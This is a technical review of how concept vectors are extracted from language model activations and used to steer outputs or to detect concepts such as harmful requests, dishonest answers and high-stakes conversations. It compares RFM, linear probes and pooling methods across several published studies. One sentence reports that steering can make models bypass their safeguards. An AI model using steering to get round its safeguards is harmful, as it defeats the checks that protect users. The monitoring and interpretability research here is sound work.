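RFM had the best ratings overall across Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The three regression methods did better than difference in means and PCA, and PCA produced no valid translations. To check GPT-4o's ratings, Beaglehole and colleagues ran 15 randomly chosen programs that it had rated 5. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other passed after they removed an extra curly brace. GPT-4o's top ratings therefore seem reliable, but this doesn't test whether it rated other programs too low.

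There is a plausible reason for PCA's failure. Let *d* be the difference between the two activations in a pair, and δ the difference in means. After the random sign flips, PCA looks for the top eigenvector of

E[ddᵀ] = δδᵀ + Cov(d)

The first term points along δ, but the second contains everything else that varies between pairs. If the pairs differ in many ways besides the programming language, the second term can dominate, and PCA then returns a direction that is mostly unrelated to JavaScript. Difference in means averages this variation out.

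Steering with RFM didn't always work either. Beaglehole and colleagues show two examples in the other direction, from JavaScript to Python, and in one of them the steered output is still JavaScript.

### Translation, poetry and the two Newtons

For human languages, the choice of method made almost no difference. Beaglehole and colleagues steered the same two models to restate 100 English sentences in Mandarin, German and Spanish, and GPT-4o rated the meaning from 1 to 4. Averaged over both models and all three languages, the five methods scored between 3.83 and 3.88, with difference in means highest and RFM and PCA both at 3.87. The test is too easy to rank the methods, since they all scored close to the maximum.

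Beaglehole and colleagues compared fewer methods on the other concepts, and only through examples. To steer Llama towards Isaac Newton or Cam Newton, they tried six coefficients with each method, steering either all layers or all but the last five. While steering with the Cam Newton vectors, they asked Llama what Newton is known for.

- The RFM-steered model described a quarterback's career with the Carolina Panthers.
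- With PCA, the model said that Newton had won basketball championships with the Los Angeles Lakers.
- With linear regression, it kept the laws of motion and added that Newton had invented the first baseball.

When asked whether Newton was born in America, the RFM-steered model replied that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta, Georgia. The model steered with linear regression described a wrestler-like figure named Dwayne "The Rock" Newton from Cincinnati. These answers suggest that the RFM vector is more specific to Cameron Newton, while the others push towards sport or America in general. But the comparison has only three prompts, and on one of them linear regression described Isaac Newton about as well as RFM did. RFM's answer to that prompt also gave his birth year as 1646, while the unsteered model correctly gave 1643.

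The poetry examples are similar. With RFM, the model answers questions about colds and grocery shopping in verse. With logistic regression, its answers are still mostly ordinary lists at lower coefficients. At another setting they become more poetic, but one of the three is empty.

Steering can also produce a false reply that fits the concept. Beaglehole and colleagues steered a model with a "river" vector and asked what kind of bank a teller went to. The model's answer was a riverbank, with the explanation that a teller is a person who studies the environment. The direction clearly affected the output, but a judge that checked only for references to rivers would count this answer as a success.

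### Graded product ratings

Steering directions can also be learned from graded labels. Beaglehole and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B Amazon reviews of household appliances, asked for a rating out of 5, and trained RFM to predict the customer's actual rating from the activations. They then asked the models to review "average" versions of 100 items while adding the resulting vector with different coefficients. As the coefficient increased, the average rating went from very negative through moderate to very positive in both models.

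They present this as an advantage over logistic regression, PCA and difference in means, whose usual forms need yes/no labels. Like RFM, linear regression can learn from graded labels, but they don't report how it did here. The experiment also doesn't show that graded labels were necessary. Varying the coefficient of a vector learned from only positive and negative reviews could also produce intermediate ratings, and earlier work had already steered sentiment with such vectors.

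### A benchmark of 512 concepts

The version in *Science* replaces these separate examples with a benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, moods, personas such as Einstein, experts in a field, and "topophiles" (people who love a particular place).

Each prompt asks for the model's thoughts on a general statement, such as "Life is what you make it". Half also have a prefix that tells the model to take on the concept, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. Davarmanesh and colleagues use 400 statements per concept in their later study with the same training data. Aberham (2026) reports in *LLM Concept Vectors*, a short summary on a company blog, that the method needs fewer than 500 training samples and under a minute on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

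To score a concept, the researchers ask the steered model five questions, such as what it finds scariest, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer fits the concept. They repeat this with several coefficients and keep the best result for each question. A score of 80% therefore means that at least one coefficient produced a fitting answer for 80% of the questions. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of concepts steered, but a score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the concepts worked on every question.

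Keeping the best of several attempts raises the scores considerably. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 74% of the time. Attempts with nearby coefficients are not independent, so the real increase is smaller, but a user who has to choose one coefficient in advance should still expect lower success rates. The test answers are also at most about 20 words long, too short to show much about whether the model stays coherent.

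The benchmark can't show that steering activates concepts that prompting can't. Its training prompts evoke each concept with a written instruction, so the vector reproduces the effect of a prompt the researchers already have. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to", but testing that claim would require a different test. Both research groups also report that steering can make models bypass their safeguards.

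### Five learners on the same data

Davarmanesh and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of learners. They ran all five on the 512 concepts with Llama-3.1-8B, using the same prompts and scoring. Radhakrishnan, one of the three researchers, helped develop RFM, so this is not an independent test of it.

They also varied which token supplies the activations. A chat prompt for Llama ends with a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. These four tokens are the same in every prompt, but their activations vary with the text before them. The *Science* study used the closing marker at every layer.

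Davarmanesh and colleagues use attention to choose a token separately at each layer, rather than using the same token at every layer. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and each token's weights add up to 1. For each of four tokens, they add up the weights it gives to the concept prefix in each prompt, then choose the token with the largest total in any single prompt. They can do this without generating steered outputs, whereas testing every combination of the four tokens over 32 layers would mean trying 4³², or about 18 quintillion, combinations.

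The table gives the average score over the five classes.

| Learner | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Newline | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | **61.3%** | 26.6% | **49.3%** | 39.9% | **78.2%** |
| Difference in means | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 74.4% |
| PCA | 49.1% | 24.2% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 55.1% | 26.8% | 44.6% | **41.5%** | 69.7% |
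| Linear regression | 34.2% | **27.3%** | 40.2% | 34.6% | 50.8% |

With the closing marker, as in *Science*, RFM scores about 5 points higher than logistic regression and about 7 points higher than difference in means. Most of that lead comes from personas and experts. Every method scores above 95% on moods, and none scores much above 10% on fears.

Changing the token has a larger effect than changing the learner. Averaged over the five learners, scores range from 26% for "assistant" to 50% for the opening marker. Averaged over the four fixed tokens, they range only from 34% for linear regression to 44% for RFM. When attention is used to choose the tokens, difference in means reaches 74.4%, far above RFM with any fixed token. Someone who compared this result with RFM at the closing marker would wrongly conclude that difference in means was 25 points better.

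The best token also depends on the concept. For RFM, the opening marker gives 74.5% on fears, compared with 10.3% for the closing marker. On moods, the opening marker gives 72.5% and the closing marker gives 99.0%. A concept that seems absent from the activations may therefore be present at a token other than the one the researchers chose.

### Where RFM's lead comes from

With tokens chosen by attention, RFM is 3.8 points ahead of difference in means. The scores by class show where that lead comes from.

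| Class | RFM | Difference in means | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7% | **75.6%** | 62.4% | 34.1% |
| Topophiles | **77.9%** | 77.3% | 60.4% | 31.0% |
| Personas | **62.7%** | 60.2% | 55.9% | 39.6% |
| Experts | **78.6%** | 61.0% | 71.8% | 52.7% |
| Moods | **99.0%** | 97.8% | 98.0% | 96.5% |

Almost all of RFM's lead over difference in means comes from the experts class. On the other four classes, the two methods differ by an average of 0.35 points.

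Another of the paper's experiments shows roughly how much the scores vary by chance. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the RFM test with a wider range of coefficients that included all the original ones. Since they keep the best result for each question, adding coefficients can't lower a score if the original answers and judgments stay the same. But the score for topophiles fell from 78% to 73%, so some answers or judgments must have changed between runs. Differences of up to about 5 points in a single class therefore mean little. RFM's 17.6-point lead on experts is much too large to dismiss as chance variation of this kind.

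Linear regression does far worse than difference in means, even though the two methods are closely related. With balanced classes and a constant term in the fit, the weights of ridge regression are

w = (C + λI)⁻¹ δ / 4

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations. If λ is much larger than the variances in *C*, *w* points along δ. Difference in means is then simply linear regression with a very large penalty. The gap of 24 points between them probably reflects a penalty that suits prediction better than steering. It is not evidence that steering needs a nonlinear learner.

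The range of coefficients may also have favoured some learners. All the vectors have length 1, and the coefficients that Davarmanesh and colleagues list depend on the model and the type of label but not on the learner. If a learner's vector is at an angle of 60 degrees to the direction that changes the text, only half of each push goes in that direction, so the vector needs twice the coefficient to have the same effect. The main test used coefficients from 0.55 to 0.8, a range too narrow to include a doubling. Searching a wider range for each learner would be fairer, especially to linear regression.

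PCA and difference in means have nearly the same average for every choice of token. The δδᵀ term in the earlier formula probably dominates here, because a prefix such as "personify someone who is afraid of marriage" moves the activations of most prompts the same way. PCA then recovers almost the same vector as difference in means, unlike in the JavaScript experiment.

### Labels that measure how strongly a prompt evokes the concept

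A prefix doesn't affect every prompt equally. Davarmanesh and colleagues give the example of telling a model to act like someone who is afraid of snakes. This instruction should affect the model's answer much more when the next question is about its greatest fear than when it is about the colour of the sky, but with yes/no labels, both prompts get a 1.

They therefore replaced the label 1 with a soft label, the chosen token's total attention to the prefix, and kept the label 0 for prompts without a prefix. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised RFM's average from 78.2% to 94.8%. The wider range of coefficients doesn't explain the gain, because yes/no labels still averaged 78% with that range.

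Linear regression gained even more, rising from 50.8% to 83.5%, so with soft labels it does better than RFM with yes/no labels. When both use soft labels, RFM still leads by 11 to 15 points on every class except moods, where the two are almost equal. This is the best evidence that RFM finds better steering directions than a linear learner given the same prompts, tokens and labels, although the concern about coefficients applies here too.

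The obvious missing competitor is difference in means, the strongest linear method with yes/no labels. Davarmanesh and colleagues write that it isn't readily suited to soft labels in its usual form. But it has a simple generalisation:

v = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ) aᵢ

where ȳ is the average label. With 0/1 labels in equal numbers, *v* points along the ordinary difference in means. With soft labels, it gives more weight to prompts that strongly evoke the concept. If this vector scored close to 95%, there would be little reason to train RFM for steering on this benchmark.

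Soft labels were less reliable on larger models. The table gives RFM's average scores.

| Model | Statements per concept | Yes/no labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 400 | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 400 | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,200 | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 400 | 74.7% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,200 | 72.1% | 85.9% |

On Llama-3.1-70B with 400 statements, soft labels lowered the score by more than 10 points. Tripling the data removed that loss, but soft labels then scored almost no better than yes/no labels. Davarmanesh and colleagues suggest that more data helps soft labels and hurts yes/no labels. The soft-label results fit this, but the yes/no scores fell on only one of the two models.

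These figures show that a ranking of models by steerability can change with the method used to extract the vectors. With soft labels, the 8B model scores higher than either 70B model. With yes/no labels and 400 statements, the newer Llama-3.3-70B scores below Llama-3.1-70B. These results complicate an observation by the *Science* study's researchers, quoted by UC San Diego, that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". They don't show that small models are easier to steer, because the range of coefficients and some details of the training differed between models.

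### Which layers to steer

Beaglehole and colleagues usually steer every layer, which is simple but may disturb layers unrelated to the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues look for a way to choose layers without testing steering on each one. At every layer, they use 500 random rearrangements of the chosen token's attention weights to check whether its attention to the prefix is significantly higher than its attention to randomly selected earlier tokens. They then rank the layers by how often it is significantly higher.

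On a sample of 25 concepts, steering the highest-ranked layers worked much better than steering the lowest-ranked ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were highest for roughly layers 5 to 20, but steering all the layers still gave the best results. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, and steering half of them worked about as well. The ranking therefore mainly helps to steer fewer layers with little loss of success.

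A probe can detect a concept accurately at a layer where adding the concept's vector has little effect on the model's answer. Choosing layers by detection accuracy alone could therefore lead to steering at layers where it works poorly.

### The limits of a fixed vector

All these methods add the same vector to every activation at a layer, whatever the prompt. This works well if a concept shifts activations by roughly the same amount in the same direction everywhere, but it can fail if the activations lie on a curve.

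Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, rotating by a seventh of a turn moves every day one day later, but no single vector can be added to every day to do the same. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday works for Monday, but it moves Friday to a point about 1.3 from the centre and closest in direction to Thursday. Difference in means would give a zero vector for "one day later", because the seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero.

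A fixed vector can still steer the model towards one particular day. Adding a large multiple of Friday's direction to any day's activation makes it point roughly towards Friday, though the result may again lie far outside the circle. So whether curvature matters depends on the change we want to make and on how the model stores the concept.

Too large a coefficient makes the model's responses incomplete or incoherent, and Davarmanesh and colleagues set the upper end of their ranges around the point where this starts. Leaving a curved region of normal activations could cause the problem, but so could any large enough change to the activations, even in a space with no curvature. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare straight and curved paths that change the activations by the same amount.

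The success of fixed vectors is surprising for the same reason. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious why adding one vector per layer should turn English answers into Mandarin, or why a classifier should be able to find that vector. According to UC San Diego, the team's next steps include adapting the method to specific inputs, as K-Steering already does.

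## Large comparisons of simple and flexible probes

RFM's developers ran the detection experiments with RFM themselves and left logistic regression at its default settings, so the experiments were not an ideal test of linear probes. Other groups have since compared carefully made linear probes with more flexible ones. On a single activation vector, a tuned linear probe usually comes within one or two points of the best nonlinear one. Which tokens a probe uses can matter more than whether it is linear.

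A probe can be flexible in two ways. It can apply a nonlinear function to one activation vector, as RFM and small neural networks do. Or it can learn how to combine the vectors of many tokens, which is called learned pooling. The usual form is the attention probe, which has two weight vectors, *q* and *v*. For a prompt with activations a₁ to a_T, it computes

score = Σₜ αₜ (v · aₜ), where αₜ = exp(q · aₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · aₛ)

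The vector *v* scores each token, and *q* determines each score's weight. If the prompt has only one token, its weight is 1 and the probe's output is v · a₁, as in an ordinary linear probe. Any advantage of this attention probe over a linear one therefore comes from the pooling.

### Logistic regression on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes/no datasets, covering topics from the sport an athlete plays to whether one sentence implies another, and trained probes on the last token's activations in Gemma-2-9B. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They used up to 1,024 training examples per probe and measured AUROC on test sets that averaged 1,945 examples.

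They compared five methods and tried ten settings of each:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' main PCA directions
- nearest neighbours, which predicts from the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- neural networks with one to three hidden layers

Logistic regression was often the best of the five methods. The last three can represent nonlinear functions, so nonlinearity evidently gave no general advantage on these datasets.

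The methods did not include RFM, and two of the nonlinear ones are poor substitutes for it. Nearest neighbours compares examples by a distance that weights every direction equally, a weakness that RFM's reweighting addresses. XGBoost's trees split on one activation at a time, but concepts tend to lie along directions that involve many activations. The neural networks are the closest match to RFM because they can also learn directions.

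Kantamneni and colleagues also made the task harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half the labels. They did this to test sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. In the small and unbalanced settings, they used validation data to pick the best method, with and without autoencoder probes among the options. Including those probes did not improve the test score on average. This procedure doesn't rank logistic regression against the neural networks in those settings.

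They compared only two methods, logistic regression and an autoencoder probe, on flipped labels and on eight datasets with altered test prompts (translated into another language, for example). Logistic regression did better on average in both cases. They also cite AxBench, another benchmark from 2025, as evidence that sparse autoencoders are not competitive for steering.

The same procedure would work well for testing RFM. Anyone with the 113 datasets could add RFM to the five methods, use validation data to choose among them, and see whether the test score improves.

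### Adding nonlinear terms one at a time

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) measured how much nonlinearity helps a probe when training data are plentiful. They used WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many written to get around safeguards. Every probe received the same input, the average of a prompt's activations over its tokens, so differences between the probes can't come from pooling.

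Their probe is a polynomial that starts from a linear probe:

score = w₀ + w₁ · a + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · a)ᵏ

Here *k* runs from 2 to 5 and *r* from 1 to 64. Training starts by fitting the linear part with logistic regression and freezing it, then adds the squared projections, freezes those, adds the cubes, and so on. Like RFM, the probe projects activations onto learned directions and applies a nonlinear function to the results. It could represent the constructed example x₁ + 2x₂x₃ exactly, because 2x₂x₃ is the difference of two squared projections.

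They tuned the logistic probe over six penalties and each nonlinear baseline over 27 combinations of settings. They chose the layer using validation data. The table gives F1 on the test prompts as a percentage, averaged over five training runs. The bilinear probe uses products of pairs of activations.

| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
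| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | **84.78** |
| Neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial | **88.86** | **85.57** | **88.05** | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe is more accurate than the linear probe on all four models, by 0.9 points on average. With 1,700 test prompts, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and repeating the training doesn't reduce it. But two probes tested on the same prompts share much of this error, so the polynomial probe's higher accuracy on every model is some evidence of a real gain.

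For Qwen3-30B, the polynomial's lead was 1.85 points on validation prompts drawn from the training collection but only 0.04 on the test set, so much of what the nonlinear terms learned was apparently specific to that collection.

Choosing a better layer can help as much as adding nonlinear terms. In Gemma-3-27B, moving the linear probe from layer 40 to layer 32 raises its F1 by 1.2 points, while adding nonlinear terms at layer 32 raises it by 0.8. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe at layer 10 scores 85.2, which is higher than the polynomial probe scores at layers 16, 20 or 24.

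The best evidence for nonlinearity comes from datasets the probes weren't trained on. Oldfield and colleagues applied probes trained on WildGuardMix with Gemma-3-27B to ToxicChat without further training. The polynomial probe caught 82.2% of the toxic messages and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless ones, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. Because the polynomial did better on both counts, a different threshold alone can't explain its lead. It also did better on both counts on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. These results come from a single layer of one model, and the polynomial's lead on WildGuardMix was also unusually large at that layer.

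The gains don't fit well with the idea that a concept depends on very few directions. The polynomial often failed to beat the linear probe when it had only one direction for each power, and Oldfield and colleagues recommend at least about 32. RFM's detectors keep between one and six directions per layer. Perhaps RFM finds better directions, but this experiment didn't include it. The experiment also didn't include small training sets, where RFM has its best results and where the researchers expect the polynomial to need stronger penalties.

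### An outside test of RFM

A bachelor's thesis by Hazenoot at Leiden compares RFM with linear probes on sentences from company reports and news. Experts had labelled the sentences for whether they concerned environmental, social or governance matters. Each topic has 2,000 sentences. The table gives AUROC for RFM's top direction, then for a linear probe on the last token.

| Topic | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
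|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.962 / **0.985** | 0.965 / **0.983** | 0.980 / **0.985** |
| Social | 0.921 / **0.964** | 0.907 / **0.963** | 0.935 / **0.966** |
| Governance | 0.877 / **0.913** | 0.863 / **0.907** | 0.873 / **0.907** |

The linear probe has a higher AUROC than the flexible probe in all nine comparisons. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so a badly placed one can't explain the difference. But the two methods did not have an equal chance to succeed.

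The linear probe used ridge regression at each layer, then logistic regression to learn a weight for each layer. For RFM, Hazenoot took the cosine similarity between a sentence's activations and the concept vector at each layer, and averaged these similarities with equal weights. An early layer that contains little about corporate governance therefore counted as much as the best layer. Hazenoot left out the last step of the published method, which fits a predictor to the projections.

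The linear probe also trained on about 1,600 sentences in each round of five-fold cross-validation, while RFM trained on 1,000 and had a single test set of 500. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for a test set of that size is 1.3 points. An error of this size could explain some of the small differences in accuracy on governance, but it is unlikely to explain the gaps of 4 to 7 points on social matters.

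The thesis therefore shows that a raw RFM concept vector, averaged over layers, is a worse detector than a fitted linear probe, but not that the complete RFM method is worse. Fitting the same logistic regression to RFM's projections, on the same cross-validation splits, would show whether it is for this dataset.

Averaging RFM's top five directions usually gave a lower AUROC than using the first alone. In Qwen3-8B, averaging lowered the AUROC on social matters from 0.907 to 0.827. Weighting the directions equally is a poor way to combine them, since the fifth may have little to do with the concept.

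The prompt wording around each sentence also had a large effect. With Gemma-4-31B on governance, RFM's AUROC was 0.735 when the prompt was a question about whether the sentence discussed corporate governance, and 0.842 when the prompt included an explanation of the term and an instruction to think step by step. This difference is larger than any of the nine gaps between RFM and the linear probe.

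### Which tokens to read

RFM's detectors read only the last token. That works if the model has gathered the relevant information there, which is more likely when the prompt ends with a question about the concept. In other settings it can be a poor choice.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways of combining tokens. Their probes detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, mostly written by people. All the probes used layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and scored each token linearly.

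The best probes used attention, a plain average, or an average weighted toward high-scoring tokens. Attention had the highest mean AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but its lead over the other two was small, and the score-weighted average slightly beat it on the test data. The last-token probe consistently did poorly. Most of the benefit therefore came from using all the tokens, and learning separate attention weights added little.

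McKenzie and colleagues also found that the plain average was best when training data were scarce, unsurprisingly, since an attention probe has twice as many weights to learn. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance, and with more examples the probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. A developer with a little time for labelling might gain more from such examples than from a more complex probe.

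A comparison can credit a type of probe with gains that come from pooling across tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues let autoencoder probes use all the tokens but kept their other probes on the last one, the autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when an attention probe was added to the other probes. A future test of RFM should give every method the same tokens.

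Results differ on whether it helps to pool by taking the maximum of each activation over the tokens. This worked poorly for Kantamneni and colleagues, who argue that single activations have no special meaning. In Hazenoot's thesis, it gave linear probes higher accuracy than using the last token in eight of nine comparisons, by nearly 2 points on social matters. The results may differ because the thesis used single sentences, where a maximum picks up fewer accidental extremes than in a long document.

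Long prompts make the choice harder. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each score 10, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags totals above 0. Suppose also that the attention probe's exponent q · aₜ is 5 higher for the harmful tokens.

| Tokens in the prompt | Average | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.78 | 7.27 | 10 |
| 10,000 | −0.98 | 1.52 | 10 |
| 100,000 | −1.00 | −0.68 | 10 |

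The average misses the harmful passage at every prompt length, and attention misses it in the longest prompt. The maximum always finds it, but a single stray high score can cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above 0, a harmless prompt of 100,000 tokens would set off a false alarm 63% of the time.

Google DeepMind faced this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them under changed conditions, including long prompts. One of their new probes, MultiMax, adds up the highest token score from each of several scoring vectors. Another averages scores over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single stray score has less influence.

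MultiMax generalised better to long prompts than a neural-network probe that averages over tokens. Both first apply a small neural network to each token, so the improvement comes mainly from the different pooling. The same study's attention probes also include such a network, unlike those of McKenzie and colleagues, so comparing one with a linear probe would mix the effects of the network and the pooling. The attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts, an error that the simple example above doesn't explain.

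Kramár and colleagues found that nonlinear probes vary considerably with their random starting weights, and recommended training many and keeping the best on validation data. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, so the result doesn't depend on the starting weights once training has converged. RFM, unlike neural networks, also avoids this dependence.

### A handful of positive examples

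Some of the behaviour developers most want to detect is rare, so they may have thousands of normal examples and only a few positive ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this case with 1 to 10 positive examples. They detected spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. The probes included logistic regression, attention probes, autoencoder probes, and one that compares an activation's cosine similarity to each class's average. In the main experiments, they fixed the settings in advance because someone with five positive examples can't spare any for tuning.

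Training on all the available negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The average AUROC of the five best probes rose by 0.045 on spam, with 1,750 negatives, and by 0.055 on dishonesty, with 340 negatives. The gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples.

The formula for difference in means shows why extra negatives help and where the benefit stops. If each activation varies independently within a class with variance σ², the estimated difference between the class averages has variance

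σ² (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.40σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.20σ², the same as with ten of each. For this method, even unlimited negatives can do no more than double the value of a balanced dataset. Logistic regression can also learn from them how activations normally vary, so its gain isn't subject to the same limit.

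The benefit did not clearly carry over to spam text messages, a different kind of text. Probes trained with many negatives had a slightly higher AUROC there, but they caught 3.1 percentage points less of the spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Attention probes had a lower AUROC when the classes were unbalanced. Learned pooling may not be the only cause, because Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the rare class more weight when training the linear and autoencoder probes but don't list this correction for the attention probes.

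This experiment also left out RFM, although RFM should help most when data are scarce. It would be difficult to choose among its 30 combinations of bandwidth and ridge with five positive examples. A fair test would use settings fixed in advance, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did for their probes.

### What the probes cost

RFM needs more memory and computation to train than a linear probe. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 activations per layer, so RFM's matrix *M* has 5,376² ≈ 28.9 million entries, or about 116 megabytes at four bytes each. A logistic probe stores 5,377 numbers. RFM can discard the matrix after extracting the directions, so it needs this memory only during training.

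The table of similarities between training examples grows with the square of their number. It takes 4 megabytes for 1,000 prompts, but would take 19 gigabytes for the roughly 69,000 that Oldfield and colleagues trained on. Solving the equations directly for that many prompts would take over 300,000 times as much computation as for 1,000.

Training RFM on a small dataset takes a modest amount of computation, though thousands of times more than logistic regression. For 1,000 prompts and 4,096 activations, the main matrix products in one RFM round take about 50 billion multiplications. RFM's developers tried 30 settings with eight rounds each, or 7,680 rounds over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Those rounds take roughly as much computation as running the model on 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens.

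The following estimates give the multiplications for one prediction at one layer of Gemma-3-27B, once its activations are available.

| Detector | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 5,376 |
| RFM directions with a linear readout | 5,376 |
| Attention probe, per token | 10,752 |
| Polynomial probe | 1.4 million |
| Full RFM kernel predictor, 1,000 training examples | 34 million |

With a linear readout, RFM's directions merge into one weight vector, so its predictions take exactly as much computation as those of logistic regression. Even the full kernel predictor needs only about 0.1% as many multiplications as the model itself, which performs roughly 27 billion per token. Saving computation at prediction time is therefore a weak reason to reduce RFM to a few directions.

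Learned pooling requires more storage for training because it needs the activations of every token. At two bytes per number, the last-token activations of 10,000 prompts take up 82 megabytes for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. If the prompts average 1,000 tokens, storing the activations of every token takes 82 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues report that training on long prompts raised their costs more than tenfold, which is why they looked for probes that could learn from short ones.

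All these probes use far less compute than asking another language model; McKenzie and colleagues estimate about a million times less. But when they allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%.

A cascade can recover much of that difference by sending only uncertain cases to the detector that uses more compute. In the Gemini experiments, passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. Oldfield and colleagues do the same within one probe, computing the nonlinear terms only when the linear part's prediction is uncertain. This often matched the full polynomial while using little more compute on average than a linear probe.

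## What a direction found this way means: the two-channel example

A direction can predict a concept almost perfectly and still differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Brain researchers who trained classifiers on multichannel recordings often took a large weight as a sign that a channel had picked up the brain activity of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use a two-channel example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to show why this can be wrong. The example also applies to logistic probes and RFM.

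### The best predictor and the signal

One channel measures the signal of interest *s* plus a disturbance *d*, such as the heartbeat. The other measures only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The difference x₁ − x₂ equals *s*, so the best predictor has weights 1 and −1. It gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although x₂ contains no signal.

Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose one activation rises with both toxicity and informal language, and another rises only with informal language. A good toxicity probe would give the second activation a negative weight to cancel the effect of informality on the first. Someone who looked only at the weights might wrongly conclude that the model associates toxicity with formal language.

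Let *s* be 1 for texts with the concept and −1 for texts without it, and let *d* be an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The activations are then

a = s (1, 0) + d (1, 1)

Changing only the concept moves the activations along (1, 0), which we call the representing direction. The examples lie on two parallel lines, x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = −1. Only a boundary parallel to these lines separates the classes for every value of *d*. With enough data and a small penalty, the logistic probe's direction therefore approaches (1, −1)/√2.

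A nonlinear learner finds the same direction. A perfect predictor is constant along each line, so its gradient at the examples has no component along (1, 1). In two dimensions, every nonzero gradient must then point along (1, −1) or the opposite way. The top eigenvector of the AGOP is (1, −1)/√2, whatever shape the predictor has between the lines. Its cosine with the representing direction is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

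The direction (1, −1) is the right answer for detection because a threshold on x₁ − x₂ is always correct, while a threshold on the projection onto (1, 0), which is s + d, is correct only 63% of the time. But if a direction only predicts a concept, selecting it with a nonlinear learner doesn't make it represent that concept.

In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the irrelevant channel, x₂, gets the larger weight. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only x₁ differs between the classes. Within each class, the channel variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2). On its own, x₂ has a correlation of only 0.04 with the label, but adding it to x₁ raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

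Both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, so the true log-odds are linear and the gradient of the true probability points along (1, 2) everywhere. An RFM that estimated this probability correctly would return the same direction as logistic regression, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with (1, 0).

### Recovering the representing direction

Difference in means recovers the concept direction, (1, 0), in the original two-channel example. The average activations are (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, so their difference is (2, 0). This relies on the disturbance *d* being independent of the label. If *d* were higher by 1 on average in texts with the concept, the difference would be (3, 1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with (1, 0). The best predictor would still be x₁ − x₂.

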